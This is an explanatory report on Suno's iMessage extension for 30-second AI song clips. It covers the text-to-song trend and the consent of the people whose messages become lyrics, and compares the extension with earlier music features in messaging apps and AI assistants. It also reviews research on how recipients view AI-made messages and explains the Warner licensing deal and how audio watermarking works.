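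These two second-hand accounts are consistent with each other, and the screenshot feature very probably exists, but first-hand confirmation is harder to find. The feature does not appear in the release notes Suno added between v5.5 and the iMessage extension, and Suno's page about the trend still has instructions for copying the words with Live Text. According to the App Store description from May, users can generate songs from images, so Suno already had some way of working from a picture. Suno has not explained how the screenshot feature separates the two speakers, or whether it removes names and times before turning the words into lyrics.

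### The people whose words become lyrics

A text-to-song video uses messages from at least two people, but usually only one of them decides to post it. None of the articles about Washam, Mansour and Ama mentions whether the daughter, the teenager or the ex agreed to the posting, though they may have. The TechRadar article also doesn't mention whether its writer asked his wife, though she may have known.

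The argument against worrying is that the texts are trivial and the songs affectionate. Upworthy found that nearly all the teenagers' messages were about food or money, and that parents were comforted to find how alike their children were. A request for seven dollars reveals very little about anyone. Some of the texts may not be real, since Mashable doubts whether all the posters are parents of teenagers.

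That defence works better for the words than for the child. The press has named Washam and Mansour, and Mansour shows her face, so their relatives, neighbours and children's classmates can easily tell whose texts they are hearing. The child also can't control how many people hear the song. A mother who shares one with friends may end up with 9.8 million views, as Washam did.

A parent would normally protect a child from this kind of exposure, but here the parent also gains the followers and the advertising money. An 11-year-old may happily agree to a funny video and feel differently at 14, and by then other people may have copied it. Apple's store rates Suno's app 13+, so Washam's daughter was too young for it by that standard.

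A former partner is an adult, but has less influence over the poster than a child living in the same house. Ama's ex sent the messages only to her, but she put them in her video, and Complex printed several in its article. Complex does not name the ex, but mutual friends could presumably guess who it is.

The list of questions at the bottom of Suno's page includes "Is it safe to paste private messages?" Suno answers that it processes the text to generate music, refers users to its privacy policy and suggests that they consider editing sensitive messages first. This is reasonable advice for protecting the person who pastes the messages. Suno does not suggest asking the other person or leaving out children's messages, although the same page encourages users to post the result under the hashtag #SunoTextSong.

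The Mashable article warns parents more directly that they are handing family conversations, some of them with minors, to a company that may store them, use them to improve its models or keep copies of the songs. The same risk applies to the extension.

Sending a song back to the chat its words came from is much less intrusive than posting it publicly. If Maya turns Tom's message about the dinner reservation into a song and sends it to him, he knows what he meant, can tell which lines the software made up, and can ask her to stop. In a group chat, the others have usually read the original message. On TikTok, strangers hear the song without this background, and Tom might find out only when somebody sends him the video.

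The extension does not keep a song in the chat where the words came from. It cannot read other messages, so it cannot check where a pasted text originated. Maya could paste Tom's message into a conversation with someone else without his knowing. Recipients could also record a clip and post it. As with a screenshot, the song's privacy depends on the people in the chat.

None of these articles describes harm, such as classmates bullying a child over a song or an ex complaining about one. This is only mildly reassuring, because the coverage is mostly about people who enjoyed posting. An embarrassed 11-year-old is unlikely to contact a journalist, and most such disputes would stay within the family.

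### Whether the trend led to the extension

Suno promoted the trend. It released a how-to video, built the web page with its own hashtag, displayed creators' TikToks there and published a playlist, Suno's *Trending*, with 16 text-to-song tracks. In his June funding announcement, which mentioned families and group chats, Shulman presented the practice to investors and the public as a typical use of Suno.

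Suno's App Store descriptions are consistent with this. In a May copy of the US listing, Suno suggests a rap song about walking the dog. In a copy from June, it suggests one made from "the texts in your group chat". The June copy lists prices in Singapore dollars, so some of the difference could be regional, but the whole description had changed and a group chat was one of its main examples.

The extension shows some signs of the trend's influence. Engadget reported Suno's suggestion that users paste in a message from a friend, which is the central idea of text-to-song. The clips are also similar in length. The first three songs in Suno's playlist last 20, 23 and 28 seconds, and the extension's clips last 30. The similar length is limited evidence of influence, since short clips also save computing time and suit a chat.

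However, Suno does not appear to have said that it built the extension because of the trend. Its release note about iMessage doesn't mention text-to-song, and neither do the launch reports by Mendes and Engadget. Suno would have had good reason to advertise a connection to a viral success, but the release note is only three sentences long and had little room for background.

The timing fits several explanations. If Suno's team could build the screenshot feature in a week, it could probably have built an iMessage extension between April and July. But Suno was also connecting its app to other parts of the phone during those months. It added support for CarPlay, Apple's system for car dashboards, in the spring and links to Notes and Voice Memos in June, so the extension could have been the next of these integrations. Shulman's idea of friends sending a song template back and forth is also closer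 to the extension's reply function than to a TikTok video.

TextTunes, a small app in Apple's store, already let people type a message in iMessage, pick a genre and send the resulting song to a friend, so the idea of texting AI songs did not depend on the trend. The idea alone was evidently not enough to attract a large audience, since the app had six ratings.

The trend gave Suno evidence of demand that TextTunes never had. It probably influenced how Suno presented the extension, especially the advice to paste in a friend's message, and it may have persuaded the company to release the extension sooner. There is much less reason to think Suno built the extension only because of the trend. Suno's direct response to TikTok was Screenshot to Song, which served people who wanted an audience, while the extension serves people who want to amuse someone they are already texting.

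## Other music features in messaging apps and AI assistants

iMessage users could send each other music almost ten years before Suno's extension came out, but only existing recordings. AI assistants later became able to generate songs, though in a chat with the assistant rather than with a friend.

### Shazam and Spotify in iMessage

Shazam's app listens to a few seconds of music and names the song. On 10 October 2016, shortly after Apple opened Messages to outside developers, Shazam (2016) announced an iMessage extension that did this inside a chat. When a song was playing, a user could open Shazam in a conversation and touch a button, and a card with the album artwork, title and artist would appear in the text field, ready to send.

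Tom could tap the card to see it full-screen. According to AppAdvice's *Shazam Now Lets You Identify and Share Songs Right Within iMessage*, he could then buy the song on iTunes, play it on Apple Music or preview it in the Shazam app. He probably needed Shazam on his phone for the full-screen view, but not to see the card in the chat. Shazam said it identified over 20 million songs a day in total, but gave no separate figure for the extension.

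Apple bought Shazam in 2018 and kept its feature for sharing songs in Messages. Apple's *Share your identified songs using Messages and more* explains how to identify a song in Messages, or pick one identified earlier, and add a comment before sending it.

Spotify released its own extension in September 2017. Huddleston (2017) reported in *Spotify’s New iMessage App Makes it Easier to Text Songs to Friends* that users could search Spotify's whole catalogue of more than 30 million tracks, so they no longer had to wait for a song to come on. The message showed the album cover, title and artist. It had no play button, and Chang noted in *Share Spotify tracks with your friends via the new iMessage app* that only a small Spotify logo indicated that the picture was a piece of music. Tapping the picture played a 30-second preview, and a link opened the full song in Spotify's main app.

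According to MacRumors' *Spotify Introduces iMessage App With Search Function for Sharing Music With Friends* (2017), Apple Music's iMessage extension played whole songs inside Messages but, unlike Spotify's, had no search, so users could send only what they had recently listened to.

Spotify's extension had the same main limitation as Suno's. Chang reported that recipients needed Spotify on their phones even to hear the preview. The Next Web's *Spotify finally lands in the iMessage App Store* (2017) adds that Spotify prompted people without the app to download it, and praises this as a way to gain users.

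Requiring recipients to have the app was less of a problem for Spotify. It already had more than 60 million paying subscribers in 2017, about 30 times the last figure Suno published before launching its iMessage feature, so a recipient was much more likely to have the app. Recipients without it could still read the title and find the song elsewhere, which isn't possible with a Suno clip about someone's dinner reservation.

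Spotify dropped the extension after a little over three years. In the Spotify community forum thread *iMessage app removed*, a user called futureblast described installing successively older versions of the app until the feature reappeared. The last version with it came out on 25 November, and the next update, on 22 January, lacked it. The iOS versions that users mentioned place this in the winter of 2020–21. A moderator then confirmed that Spotify had removed the integration, and said only that it was constantly testing features.

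In a second thread, *Spotify iMessage app missing*, another moderator said that Spotify doesn't have full influence over iMessage because Apple maintains it. But Spotify apparently made its own decision to stop offering the extension. Futureblast reported that the iMessage extension of Deezer, a rival streaming service, still worked, and a later post in the first thread describes an old copy of Spotify's extension working on iOS 15. Some angry subscribers talked of leaving, but the moderator told them that an idea needed 500 votes before Spotify would pass it to the team responsible.

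Spotify later added messaging to its own app. The feature, called Messages, began to reach users aged 16 and over in August 2025 and lets people send each other songs, podcasts and text. In early 2026, Spotify reported that almost 40 million users had sent nearly 340 million messages, or eight or nine per person over at least four months. A music company can therefore get many people to chat in its app, but the average user does so only occasionally. These figures come from a service with hundreds of millions of listeners, where people share existing recordings, so they are a poor guide to how many people would send songs they had generated themselves.

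### Suno inside Microsoft Copilot

On 19 December 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that its AI assistant, Copilot, could make songs with Suno through a plug-in that users could switch on. Suno was only just moving beyond its Discord bot at the time, so the plug-in made its generator available to many more people.

Users opened Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser, signed in with a Microsoft account, switched on the Suno plug-in and asked for a song. Microsoft's example was a pop song about adventures with the user's family. According to ETCentric's *Suno Plugin Gives Microsoft Copilot a Music Creation Feature* (2023), the plug-in made one song per prompt, while Suno's own service made two. The songs usually lasted a minute or two and came with a lyric sheet.

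Windows Latest (2024) tested the plug-in in March 2024 using Windows 11's built-in Copilot and asked for a song about clouds. The plug-in took a couple of minutes to produce one verse. The Copilot window had no way to download or share the audio, so the tester had to open the web version in Edge to do either. A recipient could play the downloaded file without Copilot or Suno.

Two minutes is fine for a birthday song but slow for answering a text, because the conversation in a group chat may have moved on by then.

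Microsoft upgraded Copilot's Suno plug-in to the v3 model in 2024. ZDNET's *Generating music using AI in Copilot just got even better* credits the upgrade with better sound and a wider range of styles. In early October 2024, Microsoft replaced Copilot with a redesigned version. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's latest refresh* reproduces a Reddit user's list of missing features, with plug-ins at the top.

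Microsoft confirmed part of this on its support page for a different plug-in, Phone. According to the page, the Copilot update disabled Phone, which was expected to return in early 2025. A note higher on the page now describes the feature as paused until further notice. Neither Neowin nor Microsoft's page names Suno, but Suno's plug-in very probably disappeared in the same update, less than ten months after the announcement.

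Suno had released its own iPhone app that July, so it no longer depended on Copilot to reach people. But its iMessage extension also relies on another company's app, and Apple could break it by changing Messages. So far Apple has been more reliable than Microsoft, since Shazam's iMessage extension has outlasted the entire Copilot plug-in system. However, Apple owns Shazam and has an obvious interest in supporting it.

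### Google's Lyria 3 in the Gemini app

Google's music feature is the closest to Suno's in purpose. In *A new way to express yourself*, Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) announced on 18 February that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, could now make 30-second tracks with a new music model, Lyria 3. They wrote that the goal was to give people a fun way to express themselves, not to create a musical masterpiece, and suggested inside jokes and memories as subjects. Their sample prompts include a request for an Afrobeat track for the user's mother about her home-cooked plantains.

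The user describes a song to Gemini or uploads a photo or video. Gemini writes the lyrics, generates the track in seconds and adds cover art. The user can download the track or copy a link to it. If Maya wanted to tease Tom about the dinner reservation, she would make the track in Gemini, switch to Messages and attach the file. That takes more taps than Suno's extension, but Tom could play an ordinary audio file without installing anything. Maya could also send it to a friend on WhatsApp or an Android phone.

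Google limits the feature to users aged 18 and over, while Suno's app is rated 13+. Both companies use family jokes in their marketing, and the age limits affect who can make such jokes. A mother can use either product to make a song from her 15-year-old's texts, but the teenager can reply with a song only through Suno. Google's limit does not stop minors from receiving a track or being the subject of one.

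Every track Gemini generates has a watermark called SynthID, which people cannot hear but software can detect. Anyone can upload a file to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. If a prompt names an artist, Gemini treats the name as broad inspiration for style or mood, and filters compare the results with existing music. Google concedes that these measures may not be foolproof.

Five weeks later, on 25 March, Google's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026) introduced a more advanced model that raised the limit from 30 seconds to three minutes and let users ask for particular parts of a song, such as an intro, a chorus or a bridge. Paid subscribers would get the longer tracks first, and these have the same watermark, according to the same post. 9to5Google's *Gemini app now lets you create 3-minute songs with Lyria 3 Pro* gives the daily allowance as 10,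 20 or 50 tracks, depending on the subscription.

The first business and education customers also got Lyria 3 Pro in March, and Google extended it to more users on 9 April (*Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app*, 2026). By the time Suno released its extension, Google had offered short personal songs for five months and had added longer ones. Suno, whose main app had long made full songs, went the other way and built a 30-second format for chats.

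### Suno in Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants

Suno returned to AI assistants in autumn 2026 with a beta called Suno MCP, named after the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Under the standard, an outside service gives the assistant a list of actions, and the assistant can request one when it is relevant to the conversation. Suno says the beta works with Claude, ChatGPT, the programming tool Claude Code and other assistants that support the standard.

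Maya could tell Claude about the dinner reservation, work with Claude on the lyrics and style, and have Suno generate the song without leaving the chat. She could also start from a voice memo or a loop, or ask for a cover, an extension or a mashup of songs she had already made. The finished song would go into her Suno library, and she could add it to a playlist from the same chat.

An assistant gives her more control over the words than the iMessage extension does. She can paste in a long exchange, ask which line would make the best chorus and reject anything Tom never said before she spends credits on the music. But this sends his messages to the assistant's developer as well as to Suno.

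Tom isn't part of this conversation, so Maya has to share the song with him afterwards, as a link or a file, which he can open without an app. If he wants to reply with a song, he has to make one from scratch in whatever software he uses.

Suno also has a stronger position with Suno MCP than it had in Copilot, where users signed in with a Microsoft account and stayed in Microsoft's product. Suno MCP users spend Suno credits, build up a Suno library, and can connect the same account to several assistants. If one assistant dropped the connection, they would still have their songs and could keep using Suno elsewhere.

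People on any Suno plan, including the free one, can use the connection, but they have to sign up for early access. Suno still describes it as a beta in its release notes.

### How the features compare

| Feature | Music | Length | Where the user makes or picks it | Does the recipient need an app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazam extension, 2016 | Existing | Preview, with links to the full song | In a chat with a friend | Probably, for the full-screen card |
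| Spotify extension, 2017 to about January 2021 | Existing | 30-second preview | In a chat with a friend | Yes, Spotify |
| Suno in Copilot, 2023 to about October 2024 | Generated | Usually 1 to 2 minutes | In a chat with an AI assistant | No |
| Lyria 3 in Gemini, since February 2026 | Generated | 30 seconds, or up to 3 minutes with Lyria 3 Pro | In a chat with an AI assistant | No, if sent as a file |
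| Suno iMessage extension, since July 2026 | Generated | 30 seconds | In a chat with a friend | Yes, Suno |
| Suno MCP, since autumn 2026 | Generated | Full songs | In a chat with an AI assistant | No, if sent as a link or file |

Almost every feature of Suno's extension had a precedent. Spotify had already put 30 seconds of music in an iMessage chat and required both people to have its app, and Google had offered 30-second songs about inside jokes. In the table, only Suno's extension generates new music in the chat where the recipient will hear it. The little-used TextTunes had done this earlier, so Suno's contribution was to offer it in an app with millions of users.

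The advantage over Gemini is therefore mostly speed and ease of replying. Maya doesn't have to open another app, and Tom can reply with his own song in the same place. In exchange, Suno gave up letting anyone listen, which the other song generators in the table allow. To send a single song to someone who doesn't have the app, Maya would do better to make it in Gemini or Suno's main app and send a file.

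## How people receive AI-made personal messages

Engadget's writer did not want to receive a Suno song and, in the launch report, welcomed the two-app requirement because it made this less likely. The writer would think less of anyone who sent a clip, and already thinks less of people who keep sending AI-generated images after repeated requests to stop. Apart from an aside about copied training music, the objection was that people can do better themselves. The writer thought making up a song about a dinner reservation and sending it as a voice note would be "infinitely more meaningful".

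Shulman wrote in *Introducing v6* (2026) that he and his colleagues founded Suno because "more people should be able to experience the joy of making music". The popularity of text-to-song videos suggests that many people do enjoy it. Plenty of them would be too embarrassed to sing into a phone, and without Suno they would probably send an ordinary text.

Engadget and Shulman could both be right, because Maya can have fun making a clip that Tom doesn't care for. Tom might also enjoy the song without seeing it as a sign that Maya made an effort or cares about him. Knowing that AI made it could change his view of Maya without changing how much he enjoys the song.

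### Songs for ill children and older people

The Songs of Love Foundation, an American nonprofit, has provided seriously ill children with personalised songs for nearly 30 years. A child or parent fills in a form with details such as hobbies, favourite foods and the names of friends and pets, and the foundation chooses a suitable songwriter. Michigan Public's *Songs of Love writes personalized music for kids* (2025) describes Logan Becker, a boy with a rare connective tissue disorder who received his song in 2020, before the foundation used Suno. He said the song made him feel that he wasn't the only one going through this. In May 2026, the Songs of Love Foundation (2026) reported a total of more than 50,000 songs.

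John Beltzer, the founder, also wanted to reach older adults with memory loss, partly because his mother had Alzheimer's. Many of them grew up with big band, doo-wop and swing, and he said he could never have found enough songwriters to write authentically in those styles. Suno gave the foundation's contributors free access to its software and announced the partnership that July in *Songs of Love Foundation* (2025). The foundation used to pay composers a small stipend, but is relying on volunteers as it expands.

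Composers for the Songs of Love Foundation disagree about AI. Thomas Jones uses Suno often, finds the work just as satisfying and compares the software to a box of crayons. Ross Orenstein, who wrote about 600 songs for the foundation, thinks AI "sterilizes the process" and now works with another group. According to a later update from the foundation (2026), the software lets songwriters with health problems keep working.

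Kenneth Aigen, who directs the music therapy programme at New York University, told Michigan Public that a song with details from a child's life shows that other people see and hear the child. A song made with Suno can still do this if a volunteer reads the form, writes about the blue bicycle and uses the software for the string section. Using Suno is harder to defend if it writes the whole song. Neither Suno nor the foundation appears to have compared how children respond to the two kinds of song.

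The partnership supports Shulman's argument that AI lets more people make songs for others. It is weaker evidence about songs sent in iMessage, because a child in hospital knows that a stranger spent time on the song, while Tom knows that Maya made hers in a chat.

### Whether people enjoy creating with AI

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg tested something close to Shulman's claim about joy in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026). In one of their three studies, 250 British adults who regularly used AI recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then rated both on seven-point scales. Positive feelings while creating averaged 5.47 for the solo work and 4.56 for the AI-assisted work. Ratings of how much love the work contained fell further, from 5.60 to 3.92, a standardised difference of 0.83. Quality ratings fell less, from 5.38 to 4.92.

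This is fairly strong evidence that creating with AI is less enjoyable than creating without it, at least for people who do both. Shulman is mostly talking about people who would otherwise make no music, and the study did not include such people. A score of 4.56 is still above "moderately" on the scale. The participants also chose which works to recall, and they may have used AI mainly for things they cared less about.

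### Whether listeners enjoy music they believe AI made

In an experiment reported in *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026), 400 British and American listeners each heard three pop songs. Half the listeners read that a human musician had made the songs, and the other half read that an AI model had. Both groups heard the same recordings, which human songwriters had composed.

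The difference was small. When the description of the creator was otherwise neutral, the AI group liked the songs about 4 points less on a 100-point scale and felt about 2 points less connected to the music. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for liking ran from 10 points lower to 2 points higher, so a modest reduction in liking is still possible. By comparison, a description of the creator's immoral behaviour lowered liking by about 7 points.

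Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that listeners might have reacted more strongly if each had heard both "human" and "AI" songs. They also used Norwegian lyrics so that the listeners wouldn't understand the words, but most of the humor in a clip about Tom's dinner reservation comes from the words.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes research in which people liked classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them, and suggests that the bias depends on genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review from August 2026, also finds that the effect varies with genre and experimental design.

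In research by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe, 88 per cent of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). Yet within a minute of pressing play, they rated the same AI-generated song equally highly whether it was labelled AI or human. They were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse the version labelled AI, for example by sharing it. Tom might therefore laugh at Maya's clip but never play it to anyone else.

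In the closest evidence on jokes, *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) showed Mandarin puns to 57 native speakers, who believed they were chatting with either an AI companion or another person. Both groups found the puns about equally funny. Their brain activity did differ, which the researchers attribute to low expectations of AI, followed by a stronger response when the pun worked. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference in the ratings. Rao and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bower and Steyvers, in which identical jokes were about as funny with an AI label as with a human one.

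Readers seem less forgiving of AI in creative writing. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that people rated creative writing lower once they learned that AI had produced all or part of it, and that the researchers' attempts to reduce this bias had little effect. A funny clip is probably closer to the puns than to a short story, but nobody has measured this.

### Whether listeners can tell

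In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer and asked them whether each was entirely AI-generated. According to Deezer (2025), 97 per cent failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock samples, two generated by AI and one taken from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

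The 97 per cent figure is the share of people who failed the test, not the share of tracks they misjudged. If they had to get all three tracks right to pass, someone tossing a coin for each one would fail 87.5 per cent of the time. The participants did somewhat worse, so the particular samples may have misled them. Three tracks are too few to conclude much about AI music in general.

Other research also suggests that identifying a melody's origin is hard. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 musically trained people to guess the origin of 18 short melodies and found only a very small link between their guesses and the true origin.

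People can care about a difference they can't hear, just as someone who couldn't tell their grandmother's handwriting from a good forgery would still want the real letter. In Deezer's survey, 80 per cent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music and 52 per cent felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell. Among people who use streaming services, 40 per cent said they would skip such music without listening, though 66 per cent would try it at least once out of curiosity. Deezer has a commercial interest in these answers because it promotes its own system for detecting and labelling AI music. The questions were also about strangers' music on a streaming service, and people have more reason to play a song from a friend.

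*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) shows that listeners' preferences can closely follow their beliefs about who made the music. Among those who misidentified which of two calm pieces was made by AI, 79.1 per cent preferred the AI piece, compared with 14.3 per cent of those who identified it correctly. These beliefs may shape preferences, or people may assume that a human made whichever piece they like.

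Tom can tell that the music is AI-made because the clip reaches him through Suno's extension, so the relevant experiments are those in which people know that AI was involved.

### Effort and care

The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships* describes an early experiment on friendship in which 208 participants imagined getting a reply from a friend called Taylor. Those who learned that AI had helped with it were less satisfied with the friendship and less sure that Taylor liked them as a close friend. According to ScienceBlog, participants reacted just as badly when a member of an online writing community had helped Taylor. In both cases they felt that Taylor had made less effort, so the technology itself was not the main problem.

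Later research found that reactions depend on the type of message. In Collins' *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, the University of Kent describes six studies with nearly 4,000 British participants, who judged people most harshly for using AI to write love letters, apologies and wedding vows. The researchers, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), conclude in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* that AI saves time but using it for social tasks can damage a person's reputation.

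In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) measured how much it matters whether recipients know that AI wrote a message. Their 647 American participants imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. About a quarter read a thank-you message from a close friend, and the others read a job application or feedback on a project. One group learned that Alex had written the email, a second that AI had generated all of it, unedited, and a third only that either was possible. A fourth group heard nothing about AI.

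People who knew AI had written the email had a much worse impression of Alex than those who knew Alex had. The standardised difference was 1.69, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. People who heard nothing about AI were as positive as those who knew Alex was the author. Impressions in the uncertain group were only slightly worse.

Zhu and Molnar estimated how strongly the uncertain group suspected AI. They treated its impression as a weighted average of the impressions in the two groups that knew whether the author was human or AI. On their standardised scale, the average was 0.39 for a human author, −0.94 for AI and 0.13 for the uncertain group. The implied probability of AI is (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or just under 20 per cent. Yet 46 per cent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks.

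These were imaginary emails of about 230 words, and having AI write the whole text is an extreme case. A real friend also has years of other evidence about the sender, which should weaken the effect.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) used short text messages, which are closer to an iMessage chat. In their second study, 280 people imagined that a friend called John had texted them after a neighbourhood event. Some messages carried a note that AI had helped write parts of them. Participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

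| John's message | Warmth without the AI note | Warmth with the AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies were large, at about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The small rises for boasting and blaming were not significant, but with only 33 to 36 people in each group, the study can't rule out small effects. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI makes a message weaker evidence about the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind. When they asked why John had used AI, about half of the reasons people gave were that he needed help finding the right words. Only 11 of 145 mentioned laziness.

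*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) draws partly on Reddit posts about AI in romantic messages. In those posts, when senders told their partners they had used AI, bad reactions far outnumbered good ones. The reaction seemed to depend on whether the partner saw using AI as a sign of care or as handing off something personal. People who ask Reddit for relationship advice are more likely than most to have had a bad experience, so the proportions may not hold for couples in general.

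### A joke song that is obviously AI

In most of these experiments, the sender uses AI for something friends normally do themselves. Hardly anyone writes and records a song to tease a friend about a dinner reservation, so Tom is unlikely to feel that Suno has replaced a song Maya would otherwise have written. The large penalties for thank-you messages and apologies therefore probably overstate his reaction.

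Researchers writing in PsyPost describe five experiments in which people imagined using AI to write birthday cards, love letters and other emotional messages. Participants felt guiltier than when they imagined writing the messages themselves, and the researchers link this to presenting the words as one's own. Maya has less reason to feel guilty because nobody will think she sang the clip.

Tom may still wonder who wrote the lyrics, and he could easily credit Suno with a clever verse that Maya wrote herself. She can avoid this by using a line he will recognise from their chat. The line also shows him that she remembered what he wrote and found it funny, which Suno can't supply.

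The findings on effort partly apply here. A clip takes very little work, and Tom knows it, so he has no reason to take it as proof of devotion. But the same is true of a typed joke, and most friends don't judge each other's jokes by how long they took. If Maya sends a clip every day, or keeps sending them after Tom has asked her to stop, the low effort will probably start to bother him. Engadget's writer described something similar with AI images.

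Serious songs are different. If Maya forgot Tom's birthday and sent him an AI-generated apology song, the experiments with apologies would apply almost directly, and they suggest that she should use her own words. Engadget's advice to sing is also plausible here, because listeners in the experiment with calm music treated small flaws as a sign of authenticity, and a voice note from an untrained singer has plenty of them. But none of these studies compared an AI song with a voice note, so the claim that the voice note would mean far more remains an opinion.

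### An experiment with real friends

No published study appears to have tested AI songs that friends send each other in a chat. A good one would recruit pairs of friends who text regularly and have one person in each pair choose a funny message from their recent conversation. The researchers would randomly assign that person to reply with a typed joke, a sung voice note or a 30-second Suno clip. In a fourth group, the friend would receive a Suno clip but be told that a hired musician had recorded it, and the researchers would explain the deception afterwards. Comparing the two groups with clips would isolate the effect of knowing that AI made the song. Both groups would need to receive the song as a plain audio file, because Suno's extension would reveal its source.

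Recipients would separately rate how funny the reply was, how much effort it took and how close they felt to the sender. Zhu and Molnar calculated that they needed 164 people per group for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.4, so four groups would require 656 pairs of friends.

The researchers should also count how many people refuse to sing. If most refuse, a voice note could be a poor alternative to Suno even if it is the more meaningful reply, because few people would send one. Repeating the exercise weekly for two months would show whether the clips stay funny after the novelty wears off.

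## The Warner agreement and the limits on Suno songs

An agreement between Suno and Warner Music Group largely determines what people may do with a Suno song after hearing it. On 25 November 2025, almost eight months before Suno released the iMessage extension, the companies announced that they had settled Warner's copyright lawsuit and become partners. Warner had sued in 2024 alongside the other two major record companies, Universal and Sony, which are still suing.

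### What Suno and Warner announced

Suno presented the deal as a partnership "to build the future of interactive music". It also bought Songkick, Warner's concert-listing service. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as part of the settlement, Suno promised to launch more advanced, licensed models and retire its existing ones. Warner's artists and songwriters would be able to choose whether Suno could use their names, voices, likenesses and compositions in new products.

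Warner's announcement also included a plan for downloads, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. People on the free plan would be able to play and share their songs but not download them. Subscribers would get a limited number of downloads each month and could pay for more.

Suno's rival Udio had gone further a month earlier. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits* reports that Udio switched off downloads for everyone after settling with Universal, then gave users 48 hours to download past songs when they protested. Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, argued in February 2026 for "open studios, not walled gardens". A walled garden is a service that keeps users' work inside it.

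Suno carried out its own version of the plan in stages. On 6 August 2026, it announced watermarks, fingerprints and a policy to limit mass distribution on streaming services. On 10 August, it published the download limits and new terms of service, both effective from 3 September. The licensed models followed on 9 September.

### The v6 models and who gets paid

Suno developed v6 with Warner, with the German music company BMG, and with Believe, a French distributor of independent artists' music that owns the distribution service TuneCore. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Axios that his team built v6 from scratch and trained it on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users. At launch, Suno was only starting to add music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists, so Constantin's headline was slightly early in crediting the BMG catalogue too.

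Constantin points out that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used, how much music they contained or how it carried out the training. The old models may also still influence v6 despite their retirement. Brody said that v6 incorporates technical lessons and knowledge of listeners' preferences from earlier models. If the user data includes songs people generated with those models, v6 may also have learned indirectly from the recordings Warner said Suno used without permission.

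Free users get v6-mini, while subscribers also get v6, the most polished model, and v6-wild, a less predictable one. Shulman says v6-mini is faster and more efficient than v6 and beats every other company's free model, though he gives no test results. CostBench's *Suno Free Plan 2026* (2026) lists the same daily credits and shared queue as before, along with audio uploads of up to eight minutes.

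Brody said that Suno shares revenue with rightsholders, but he declined to disclose the terms. Without them, nobody outside the companies can calculate what Warner earns, if anything, when a free user sends a song to a friend.

According to Constantin, the labels are paid from the launch of v6, while artists have to wait for products that do not exist yet. Shulman describes these products as opt-in experiences built around individual artists, who will be paid if they take part. The singer Ali Gatie is already trying this by letting fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno.

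Some musicians doubt that the money will reach them. *Suno's September 2026 Terms of Service* (Rick, 2026), a pseudonymous user's comparison of Suno's announcements with its contracts, cites a Reuters report that the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal in June. The union alleges that the two companies licensed its members' recordings for AI training without proper authorisation or payment.

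Believe blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno in April, but in September it agreed to let some of them reach streaming services through Believe and TuneCore.

### Screening, watermarks and fingerprints

Suno screens some user input before it generates a song. If a prompt names an artist, Suno's software replaces the name with a description of the musical style, according to Shulman (2026) in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*. Suno also screens uploaded audio and lyrics with help from outside companies, including Audible Magic, which identifies recordings, and Musixmatch, which has a large database of lyrics.

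This screening protects songwriters. If Maya recorded a hit from the radio as her prompt, it could catch the song, assuming that Suno applies the screening in the iMessage extension. It would not catch a friend's text used as lyrics, such as Tom's message about the dinner reservation, because no catalogue of lyrics contains that text.

Watermarks and fingerprints help software recognise a song after it leaves Suno. Shulman did not say which methods Suno would use.

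To add a simple watermark, the software takes a secret, random-looking sequence *w*, in which every value is either +1 or −1. It scales the sequence down by a small factor *a* and adds it to the music *x*, sample by sample:

*y* = *x* + *a* × *w*

To find the watermark, a detector multiplies each sample of *y* by the corresponding value of *w* and averages the results. The music is unrelated to *w*, so its contributions are positive about as often as negative and nearly cancel out. The watermark's contributions are always positive, because *w* × *w* is always 1, and they average *a*.

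Suppose the watermark's strength, *a*, is a hundredth of the music's typical strength. In an idealised case, the remainder left over from the music is its typical strength divided by the square root of the number of samples. After one second, or 44,100 samples, the remainder is typically 1/210 of the music's strength. The watermark is then only about twice as strong as the remainder, so the result could be a coincidence, and one second is too short for reliable detection. After 30 seconds, the remainder is 1/1,150 of the music's strength, and the watermark is more than 11 times as strong as the remainder. A whole iMessage clip is therefore long enough for reliable detection under these conditions.

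A watermark can also carry a small amount of information. In its new terms, Suno reserves the right to mark a song to show which plan it came from and whether the user downloaded it with permission. A streaming service that can read the mark could then reject a song from a free account.

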